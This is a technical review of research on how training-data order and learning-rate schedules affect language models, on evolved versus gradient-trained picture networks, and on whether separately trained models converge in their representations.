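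The order of training data could affect a language model's accuracy, its preference between two acceptable answers where the data leave the choice open, or its representations. Researchers have tested the effect on accuracy in pretraining on models with up to 7 billion weights, and in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, on models with up to 14 billion. They have tested the effect on preferences in models of these sizes only through fine-tuning, and have hardly tested the effect on representations.

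### Good data and small steps

Many experiments on accuracy confuse the effect of the data's order with the effect of the learning rate. The learning rate scales every step, so the effect of a piece of text depends on how high the rate is when the text arrives. Suppose a developer sorts the text from worst to best and lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, from 0.003 to 0.00001. If the gradients stayed the same size, the last quarter of the text would account for under 3% of the total length of all the steps, and the last tenth for about 0.2%. The best text would barely change the model. If the text were shuffled, some of the good text would arrive early, when the steps are large. A curriculum can therefore look useless even if the order itself helps.

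Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, training models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, sorted text gave a clearly lower loss on held-out text than shuffled text did. The advantage shrank with longer or deeper learning-rate decay, until it was negligible.

Developers lower the learning rate because small steps reduce the noise from using a small batch of text at a time. Luo and colleagues instead kept the rate constant and reduced the noise by averaging the weights of the last six saved copies of the model. The table gives average scores on eight standard benchmarks.

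| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Sorted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.13% | 49.73% | +0.60 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56% | 50.34% | −0.22 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.94% | 50.95% | +1.01 |

The benchmark results fit the explanation only loosely. Under the cosine schedule, models trained on sorted text scored higher than those trained on shuffled text, despite having a higher loss. The best result for sorted text beats the best for shuffled text by only 0.39 points, and with one score per setting, chance is hard to rule out. The gain was 1.2 points when good text was scarce and most of the data was ordinary.

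The lower loss may also be partly a recency effect. The held-out text was high-quality, so it resembled the last text the models trained on in the sorted order. When the researchers sorted the training text from best to worst instead, the loss on the held-out text rose during training.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a more direct test, with over 250 runs on models of 630 million and 2.99 billion weights. The models learned from web text and a fixed amount of mathematical text. Changing only the learning rate reversed which of two data orders worked better. When the rate fell throughout this phase, the models did better on mathematics if the mathematical text came in early, mixed with web text. Saving all the mathematical text for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high when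 the mathematical text began and lowering it only over the last 10–40% of the period that included it.

The best time to show a model good data can depend on the learning-rate schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that adding more curated text in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes retraining models with the same good data in a different tenth of the run each time. When the learning rate dropped in steps, the best place for that data could be well before the end.

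### Three curricula for small models

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, changed the order of a full-length pretraining run. They used Pythia, a family of language models built for research, in sizes of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with a smaller comparison at 1 billion. Every model trained on the same passages, 300 billion tokens in all. One order was random, and the others sorted passages by the average age at which people learn their words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of their verbs. The formula for the last is

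verb variation = (number of different verbs) / √(total number of verbs)

so a passage with 16 verbs, 12 of them different, scores 3.

These curricula differ somewhat from what a teacher would choose. The frequency curriculum puts rare words first, and much of the computer code gets a low score and comes early because the word lists don't cover it. But passages with low scores did tend to be easier for the trained models to predict.

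Final scores differed mainly on a few kinds of grammar. The table shows how often models preferred the grammatical sentence in each pair. Guessing would give 50%. The first test covers clauses such as "what Mary saw", and the second covers phrases such as "at least two".

| Model size | "What Mary saw": verb curriculum | Random order | "At least two": frequency curriculum | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
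| 14M | 54.6% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| 31M | 74.2% | 55.5% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| 70M | 77.5% | 63.9% | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| 160M | 76.2% | 75.0% | 80.5% | 95.3% |
| 410M | 82.2% | 83.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because they showed differences, so the table exaggerates the typical effect of order. Some scores also vary erratically with model size, which suggests chance. On another test, models trained with the frequency curriculum scored 70.0% at 31 million weights, 26.6% at 70 million and 71.7% at 160 million. The researchers trained models with extra random seeds only at the two smallest sizes.

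They also measured how stable training was. The gradient noise scale compares how much the gradient varies from batch to batch with the size of the average gradient:

gradient noise scale = (total variance of the gradient) / ‖average gradient‖²

Random order gave noisier gradients than the curricula did in models of up to 70 million weights. In models of up to 160 million, it also led the output layer, which turns the model's activity into predictions, to rely heavily on a few directions late in training, and the loss rose. This did not happen with the curricula. At 410 million weights the differences had mostly disappeared, probably because larger models have more room in the output layer.

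Reversing the verb curriculum in the 31-million-parameter model removed much of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of the sorting mattered. But the output layer still turned out better than under random order. Sorting in either direction therefore helped the output layer, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from putting easy text first.

One possible cause is that sorting also changes when the model trains on each kind of source. The frequency curriculum, for example, put more code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text late. Sorting passages separately within each source would help show whether difficulty or subject matter was responsible.

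There is little evidence from larger models. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two models of 7 billion weights after 10 billion tokens of training, one of which was given ordinary prose in order of increasing complexity. That model was much better at predicting code and slightly better at mathematics, but slightly worse on general benchmarks. The gain on code is puzzling because the curriculum left code in random order. Each model was also trained only once. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), three orders of the same early training data led to nearly equal perplexities, between 7.67 and 7.70. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make prediction as uncertain, so lower is better.

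### Easy problems first

Artificial puzzles allow a more careful test because researchers can set their difficulty. Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, used 12 tasks with 33 ways of making them harder, and tested each way with three lengths of training, for 99 comparisons. The title refers to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of material with the least work. In this case, what moves is the probability of drawing each level of difficulty, which shifts gradually from easy to hard.

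In 92 of the 99 comparisons, small transformers trained on problems from easy to hard did better on the hardest level than those trained from hard to easy. Both groups had the same total training at each level. But the easy-to-hard networks had trained on the hardest problems just before the test, so recency could account for some of their advantage.

In another of their experiments, every network had the same final stage of training on one difficulty level, after different amounts of practice on another. Networks learned the hardest levels much faster if they had first practiced on easier problems. According to the fitted averages, networks with this practice needed only about 6% of the final stage to reach the accuracy that networks without it reached halfway through. This looks like bootstrapping, although the networks with earlier practice also had more training in total. Practice on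 hard problems often helped even more with easier ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on going from simple to complex.

The advantage of easy-to-hard order didn't carry over to pretrained models. Shin and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned three language models of 1 to 3 billion weights on science and reasoning questions, again with three lengths of training. The easy-to-hard order didn't do best on the hardest questions in any of the nine combinations.

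The difficulty ratings for these questions were less reliable than those for the puzzles, so the researchers also pretrained their own networks on a mixture of puzzles. As pretraining grew fivefold, the gap between easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order fell from 13.5 percentage points to 2.3, partly because networks with more pretraining had less room to improve. But the error rate on the hardest level under random order fell only from 15.3% to 6.3%, so the effect of order shrank faster than the errors.

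Order effects in fine-tuning can also vanish on repetition. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 761 fine-tuning experiments on 12 models, mostly to test whether the order and grouping of mathematical skills mattered. The largest effect of order was 6.2 percentage points, but two repeats of the same comparison gave +1.0 and −1.5 points. When researchers compare many orders, one will always score highest, and the more orders they try, the larger its lead will be by chance.

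### Which word orders are easy to learn

A curriculum can also change what a model learns easily. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained transformers, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, on 96 artificial languages. The languages differ in features such as whether the verb comes before its object and whether adjectives come before nouns. The training sentences had three to eight words and came either in random order or in six stages from short to long. Each later stage included a few sentences of every earlier length.

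If order had no effect on which languages are easy, the 96 perplexities should rank the languages similarly under both orders. For LSTMs tested on sentences of three to eight words, the correlation between the two sets of perplexities was only 0.04. Correlations between the two orders were generally lower than those between different seeds with the same order, which suggests that order has a systematic effect beyond the usual variation between runs.

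For all six orders of subject, verb and object, LSTMs trained on a curriculum from short to long sentences did worse on sentences of up to ten words but better on sentences of 11 to 20 words. The training data contained no sentences that long, so it did not determine how a model should handle them.

Linguists want to know whether languages that are easy for models are also common in the real world. When the training data was in random order, simple recurrent networks tended slightly to do better with common word orders on sentences of nine or ten words (a correlation of −0.17 between perplexity and frequency). With the curriculum, the tendency reversed (0.21). On the longest sentences, all three kinds of model still did better with common word orders.

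The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of order. In the last stage, 75% of the sentences had eight words, and training continued until the model stopped improving, while the earlier stages lasted two passes each. Models trained with the curriculum therefore saw a different mix of sentences, with many long ones just before the test.

### Two conventions for the same answer

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, separated what a model can do from which convention it follows. Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems. Half the training answers used convention A and half used convention B. The test problems didn't indicate which convention to use, and Chen scored them under both:

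capability = (accuracy under A) + (accuracy under B)

share of B = (accuracy under B) / capability

In the main experiment, A was the correct answer and B was that answer plus one. A model trained with both in every batch scored 31.0% under A and 21.8% under B, for a total capability of 52.8%. A model trained on all of A and then all of B scored 6.7% and 44.5%, for a total of 51.3%. A benchmark that accepted only A would show a collapse in ability, although the second model could solve about as many problems as the first. For nearly half the problems that both models solved, the preferred convention changed, almost always from A to B.

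Chen then trained models on the same data in ten arrangements, with a falling and a constant learning rate. These are some of the resulting shares of B:

| Arrangement | Falling rate | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both conventions in every batch | 41.3% | 36.3% |
| Switch convention every step | 44.9% | 42.5% |
| Switch every 27 steps | 40.7% | 56.5% |
| Switch every 54 steps | 49.2% | 81.6% |
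| All of A, then all of B | 86.9% | 85.0% |

Each block of training pulls the model towards its own convention. With a falling rate, the last few blocks pull only weakly, and the earlier pulls largely cancel out. With a constant rate, the last block pulls at full strength. Chen derives an approximate limit on the difference that order can make:

effect of order ≤ constant × (length of one A-and-B cycle) × (greatest influence of any one moment on the final weights)

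The arrangement of the data sets the length of the cycle, while the learning-rate schedule affects how much influence each moment of training has. This may help explain why studies disagree about whether order matters. Chen notes that Elgaar and Amiri's models also trained with a falling learning rate, which may have hidden some effects of their curricula.

The model in the last row, which learned all of A and then all of B, restarted its learning-rate schedule in between, and the others did not. In a separate test, Chen found that splitting the schedule in two changed the share by 11.6 percentage points even when the order stayed the same. The restart therefore probably contributed to the rise from 49.2% to 86.9%, but its effect is too small to explain all of it.

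Adding one to every answer isn't an acceptable convention, but Chen also used a set of problems where A wrote answers as numerals and B spelled them out. Capability again stayed fairly steady, between 33% and 38.5%, while the share of B ranged from 0% to 69% across the training conditions. Chen didn't compare learning-rate schedules on these problems, so the evidence about schedules comes from the add-one rule.

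The effect looks like recency rather than lock-in, since the model tends to adopt whatever it learned last. Chen nearly eliminated the effect by marking the convention in each problem, which let the model learn both conventions and use the one requested.

Chen suggests that LeDoux found a much larger effect of order because LeDoux's networks started from random weights. A pretrained model can already solve problems and write answers, so order can affect only what the model has not already learned in pretraining. Shin and Alvarez-Melis's puzzle experiment supports this explanation, since the effect of order shrank as pretraining increased.

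### The same phases at different speeds

Elgaar and Amiri come closest to testing whether the order of pretraining data changes a language model internally. At intervals during training, they took 14 measurements of the weights, such as their overall size. They fitted a hidden Markov model to runs of the 14-million-parameter model under all four orders. A hidden Markov model describes training as a series of moves between a few hidden states. With five states, training went through the same sequence of phases under every order. Runs with the frequency curriculum spent longer in the second phase, and runs with the other two curricula spent longer in the third. PolyPythias, an earlier set of Pythia runs, had shown similarly consistent phases across seeds.

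Some agreement between the runs was likely because the researchers fitted one model to all of them. Every data order therefore had to use the same five states, although the runs could still have moved between them in different ways. The measurements also give little information about which features a network has learned, so runs can share phases and still have very different representations. For example, two tables of numbers arranged on circles at different frequencies, as in modular addition, can have exactly the same overall size even though their CKA is zero.

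*Fresh in memory* showed that a language model's activations reflected the order of its training. Its runs all followed a sequence of stages, however, so it doesn't show how much two models would differ if they read the same text in different orders. Elgaar and Amiri's small models would be well suited to measuring this, because they include several seeds for each order. If CKA similarity were lower between models trained in different orders than between models that differ only in seed, order would have an effect beyond that of the seed.

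## Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can check a language model's answer to every possible prompt, so researchers who compare two models see only a sample of what the models do. A network that draws one small picture has few enough inputs to test them all. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two such networks that draw what looks like exactly the same skull, and found that the networks build it from very different parts. The researchers argue that much of the difference comes from the order in which the networks acquired those parts.

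### A network whose neurons are pictures

Both networks are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN takes the position of one pixel (x, y and the distance from the centre) and returns that pixel's colour. Running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also produces one number for every position, so researchers can view those numbers as a picture too.

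Some of the neurons use functions with built-in regularities. One is

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

which is 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Anything the network computes from g(x) and y alone is therefore the same on the left and right.

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then made random changes to the networks that drew the parents to produce the next 15. A change could alter a weight or add a neuron or connection, so networks that started small grew over time. Visitors could publish their favourites, and others could breed from them. The site set no target, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots.

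The second skull came from gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same computation. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. Training could in principle have reached the evolved network's weights, since the architecture was the same.

### One mechanism for two eyes

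In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the end. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron pictures. The conventional network's neurons show irregular, finely detailed patterns through all 12 layers, and the left and right sides match only in the output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens the mouth, changing another makes an eye wink, and most changes leave a recognisable skull. In the conventional network, such changes distort the picture and break its symmetry.

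Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms represent a single concept, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps different concepts independent. They present this as an ideal that the evolved networks approach.

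For example, suppose a network has to draw eyes at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. It could draw an eye wherever g(x) is 0.56. Changing 0.56 to 0.40 would then move both eyes outwards, to about 0.6 and −0.6. Another network could draw the same face using one neuron for the left eye and another for the right. Its representation of the eyes would be fractured, so changing a number in one neuron would move only one eye. If the change also bent the mouth, the eye and the mouth would be entangled.

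*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes, in causal terms, representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. The two skull networks come very close to behavioural convergence, since their outputs match across the whole picture, but they show no sign of representational convergence. Mutlu's digit networks, by comparison, matched in accuracy but classified some images differently.

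### How strong the comparison is

The evidence is mostly visual. Kumar and colleagues report neither a fracture score nor CKA. They chose which weight changes to include in the paper, aiming for representative examples that showed both networks at their best. They published the full set online.

They did check several other explanations:

- **Other pictures:** A butterfly and an apple gave the same contrast. One weight in the evolved apple swings only the stem, while in the conventional apple, weights that change the size also change the stem.
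- **Ordinary neurons:** Conventional networks built only from ReLU units were also disorganised. Some of their neurons showed skull shapes, but with fine patterns on top that cancelled out by the final layer.
- **Rotation:** A tidy representation can look messy if its features don't line up with individual neurons. The researchers therefore rotated each layer to the directions in which its activity varied most. This made the conventional skull look slightly more organised, but nowhere near as much as the evolved one. Varying the weights in random directions also distorted it.

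The rotation test makes it unlikely that the networks differ only in their coordinates. It doesn't show what information the conventional network lacks. A linear probe could test whether a pixel's distance from the midline can be read from that network's middle layers, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Symmetry first, then a face

Symmetry appeared somewhere between the 20th and 36th steps in the evolved skull's ancestry. A pattern with eyes and a mouth came later, but before anything looked like a skull. Each network inherited the parts its ancestors already had, so the skull's two sides shared one mechanism from the beginning.

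The conventional network was trained directly on the finished picture. Its loss rewarded it for getting both sides right, but not for using the same mechanism for both. Once the picture was correct, the loss put little pressure on the network to reorganise. Kumar and colleagues argue that merging separate mechanisms later is probably difficult, if it is possible at all, which would make the fracture a case of lock-in.

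This account is plausible, but the two histories differ in much more than order. The evolved network grew and changed by random mutation, while the conventional network had a fixed size and changed by gradient descent. The conventional network also never trained on the skull's ancestors, so the two networks learned from different material as well as in a different sequence.

People's choices matter too. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to find symmetry attractive, so visitors may have put it into the pictures by choosing symmetric ones. Breeding also favours networks that respond well to mutation, because a lineage continues only if someone likes its altered offspring. Varying a weight is very similar to a mutation, so the test on which the evolved skull did well resembles the process that produced it. The conventional network's training included no comparable process.

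The choice of target also favours the evolved network. That network produced the picture, so a compact, symmetric solution was certain to exist. There may be no equally tidy network for a photograph of a street.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the network's growth may have contributed. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm, without people, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that mutation and growth are not enough, although a larger network isn't necessarily more fractured. The experiment also removed people and added a target at the same time, so it can't separate the effects of those two changes.

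### Tidier networks from gradient descent

Two later studies found that networks trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture directly sometimes develop symmetric neurons, so a history of symmetric ancestors isn't necessary for them.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved skull's pattern of connections, randomised the remaining weights and trained the network again. Many of its neurons became symmetric, though the result was fragile and less organised than the original. Kumar and colleagues had failed to reproduce the skull in three attempts with the evolved wiring, but they had used the wiring in its raw form, before rewriting it in layers. The wiring is a product of the evolved network's history, so part of that history's contribution may be structure rather than learned weights.

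Do and colleagues also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearly symmetric patterns, even though the method had no evolved wiring to copy. Other ways of pruning to a similar size didn't work, and neither did using 11 or 13 layers instead of 12.

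The study adds a numerical score, which the original comparison lacked. The researchers changed each nonzero weight slightly and had a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, judge the resulting picture. The score is the share of weights that passed. Their pruned networks scored between 0.05 and 0.28, and the evolved ones apparently between 0.57 and 0.86. However, Do and colleagues describe the test inconsistently. In the main text, a weight passes if the picture still shows the same object. In the printed prompt, the question is whether the picture has meaningfully changed, so a "yes" could mean that the weight failed.

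Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead of the wiring. Alongside the drawing network they trained a second network, which tries to compress the first one's activity and then reconstruct it. The drawing network minimises

total loss = error in the picture + λ × error in the reconstruction

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this pushes the neurons towards regularity. In one version, the second network had to squeeze each neuron's entire picture into two numbers.

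The successful networks drew the butterfly with more symmetric neurons than the conventional network did, although they drew its small body slightly less well. The results varied with the random seed, and the researchers tuned the settings by trial and error. A similar penalty helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. With the best version, the median run answered new problems correctly after 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 for ordinary training with weight decay. This supports the idea that regular representations help a network generalise, but it doesn't test whether order produces them.

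Lehman and Stanley, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also worked on this one. It describes the earlier path-based explanation as something the first paper "speculated", and suggests that a penalty can steer gradient descent onto a better path. In both studies, networks became tidier without first learning a simpler symmetric picture. The evolved skull's sequence is therefore not the only way to get symmetric neurons, though it may still be an effective one.

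### AI models in place of people

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and let vision-language models choose the pictures (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). Kumar was one of the researchers. The models saw 15 pictures at a time, as people had, and published one after 20 generations. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and lasted 2,000 sessions.

The study mainly measured the variety and quality of the pictures. The models often bred near-copies of the same few forms, while people seemed to take bigger leaps. One lineage bred by people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while one bred by the models reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

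In an appendix, Earle and colleagues examined one skull that the models had bred. They varied each weight in its network and looked at the changes that altered the picture most. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still resembled a skull, unlike the conventional network's picture. But no weight cleanly opened a mouth or closed an eye. By this informal test, the network fell between the other two.

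That is what we would expect if mutation and growth make a network robust, and human choices then give it meaningful parts. But it is a judgement by eye about one skull, which was cruder than the original. The researchers point out that the difference between evolution and gradient descent could explain the result. The models also had something of a goal, because they were instructed to evolve pictures of familiar objects. The study included runs in which every choice was random, and examining a network from those would help show how much the models' choices contributed.

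| Network | How it changed | What guided it | Wiring | Internal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder skull | Mutation | People's choices | Grew | Symmetric, with separate parts |
| Skull bred by AI models | Mutation | AI models' choices | Grew | Robust, but without clear parts |
| Conventional skull | Gradient descent | Error in the picture | Fixed | Irregular |
| Skull with evolved wiring | Gradient descent | Error in the picture | Fixed, copied from the evolved skull | Partly symmetric |
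| Butterfly with a penalty | Gradient descent | Error plus irregularity | Fixed | More symmetric, for some seeds |

No two of these networks differ only in the order of their experience. A cleaner test would train identical networks by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, some in the original order and others in reverse, and then train all of them on the skull for a long time. If only the original order led to shared mechanisms for the skull's two sides, that would be good evidence for Kumar and colleagues' explanation. They mention that gradient descent might be led along a similar route, but they did not try it.

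### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. Pretraining mixes arithmetic with calculus, so a model trains on calculus problems before its arithmetic is good enough to build on. It might therefore develop separate shortcuts for the arithmetic inside calculus problems, much as the conventional network uses separate mechanisms to draw the two sides of the skull.

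This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times it was tried, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4's arithmetic may have become unified, or that it may still be fractured but have had enough training to cover more cases. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it, researchers can't settle the question from answers alone and would have to look inside the models.

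Sheppard and colleagues point to studies in which language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week with regular shapes. They suggest that representations may be more unified for topics with plenty of training data and more fractured where data is scarce. A single skull can't test this. As a first step, Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it begins to use one mechanism for both sides of a skull. Do and colleagues trained a single network on the skull, butterfly and apple together and found no such organisation even after pruning, but training on three unrelated pictures encourages a network to share its parts much less than training on eight skulls would.

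## Do separately trained models come to represent things alike?

Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks produce the same picture from very different parts. Many researchers nevertheless expect large, capable models to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. In the best-known version of this idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks with different goals and different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could infer that world from either.

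If capable models all end up with the same representation, the order in which they learned can have little effect on it. The hypothesis that they converge is therefore the most direct challenge to the idea that what a model learns early has a lasting effect on its concepts.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes. One is that models now learn many tasks at once. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can represent cats in many ways, but one that must also name breeds and describe photographs has fewer options. Size may matter too. If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, while large ones can all come close to it. Finally, a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this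 tendency grows with size.

The argument about tasks is consistent with some of the differences between small networks. A network can perform modular addition using any of thousands of sets of frequencies, and Mehrer and colleagues' image networks differed mostly in how they represented photographs within a category, which their training did little to constrain. Training on more tasks might remove much of that freedom, but it would do less to reduce differences that never affect a network's output.

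Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Imagine a world made up of separate events, and a learner that judges whether two observations tend to occur close together. At its best, a common way of training such a learner makes the similarity of two observations equal to their pointwise mutual information, give or take a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose boats and water each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1%. They appear together five times as often as that, so their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for photographs and descriptions, so a vision model and a language model should arrive at the same similarities.

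Real pictures and sentences do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their argument also assumes that each learner has enough data and finds the best solution. If learning is path-dependent, the order in which a learner learns things may keep it from finding that solution.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured similarity with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, it takes the k items that each model places closest and counts how many appear on both lists:

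score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

In this made-up example, the vision model processes photographs of five items and the language model processes their captions. Each list starts with the nearest item.

| Item | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | Shared if k = 1 | Shared if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 | 2 |
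| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 | 2 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 0 | 2 |
| Car | truck, cat | truck, wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 | 1 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6, with k = 1 and 8/10, or 0.8, with k = 2. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but one places the dog closer to the wolf and the other places it closer to the cat. Only the stricter k = 1 score is sensitive to that difference. Neither score depends on how far away the neighbours are, so two models can match perfectly on neighbours without reaching representational convergence, which requires the whole arrangement to be the same up to rotation and scale.

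Huh and colleagues used this score to compare 78 vision models with various designs, training objectives and training data. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the weak ones. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, with k = 10. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, and more detailed captions improved the match further.

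The score still reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the two models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences.

They also review experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer. The combined networks could perform well, even when one was trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones, which fits Mehrer and colleagues' finding that networks differ least in their first layer.

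### Scores that rise with size

A similarity score can go up as models grow even if their representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify width and depth as causes. Wider models describe each input with more numbers, which gives unrelated representations more ways to line up by accident. This affects CKA, the similarity score that compares all pairs of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average value when the inputs are paired at random:

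chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which their activity varies. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations would score about 0.10 if both had an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.29 if both had an effective dimension of 300. The chance level for the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), regardless of width.

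Depth inflates both scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304. With more comparisons, the highest score will usually be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data so that pictures and captions no longer match. They find the highest score over all the layers again, repeat this with many different shuffles, and set a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is then

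calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.14 if the threshold is 0.30.

They applied this method, called null calibration, to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As language models improved, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a complete geometry. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with identical distances would also have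 identical neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, since the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item, and counts how many links two models share. Stronger models shared more links even after calibration, which suggests some agreement beyond small neighbourhoods. The trend weakened when the links also had to match in length, but that test is severe. Even at the setting the paper calls moderate, a link 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match.

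Shi and colleagues doubt that the minimum spanning tree reveals much about global structure. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. Counting shared links is therefore mostly equivalent to computing the neighbour score with k = 1.

They also think it is too early to give up on global convergence. Calibrating the highest score over all layers makes the threshold depend on whichever layers have the highest chance scores, and in some model families this threshold grows at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only final layers, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tried.

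Huh and colleagues limit extreme values before rescaling each representation, and this step reversed the direction of the trend. With it, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ language models agreed more with vision models, and the correlation between size and agreement was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbours. Without it, larger models agreed less, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. This makes even the local trend look less secure than Gröger and colleagues' results suggest.

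### A thousand pictures or a million

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a Volvo may be any other car, because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of a million, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption that mentions the same model of Volvo. The two neighbours would then be different, though both are sensible matches.

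Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how much this matters by enlarging the gallery, the set of possible neighbours, from 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to one million and then 15 million. With k fixed at 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they kept k at a hundredth of the gallery, the score stayed about the same. But in a gallery of one million, that is 10,000 neighbours, so the stable score shows that the models agree on broad categories, not that they agree on which pictures are most alike.

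The link between ability and similarity depended on k in the same way. Stronger language models had representations more similar to a vision model's when k was a hundredth of the gallery size, but this trend disappeared in the million-item gallery with k = 10.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models and the small gallery. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement levelled off for recent models instead of following the earlier upward trend. It partly followed that trend when they used two of the older measures, which are closer to plain language prediction. They used the same vision models throughout, so better ones might still raise agreement.

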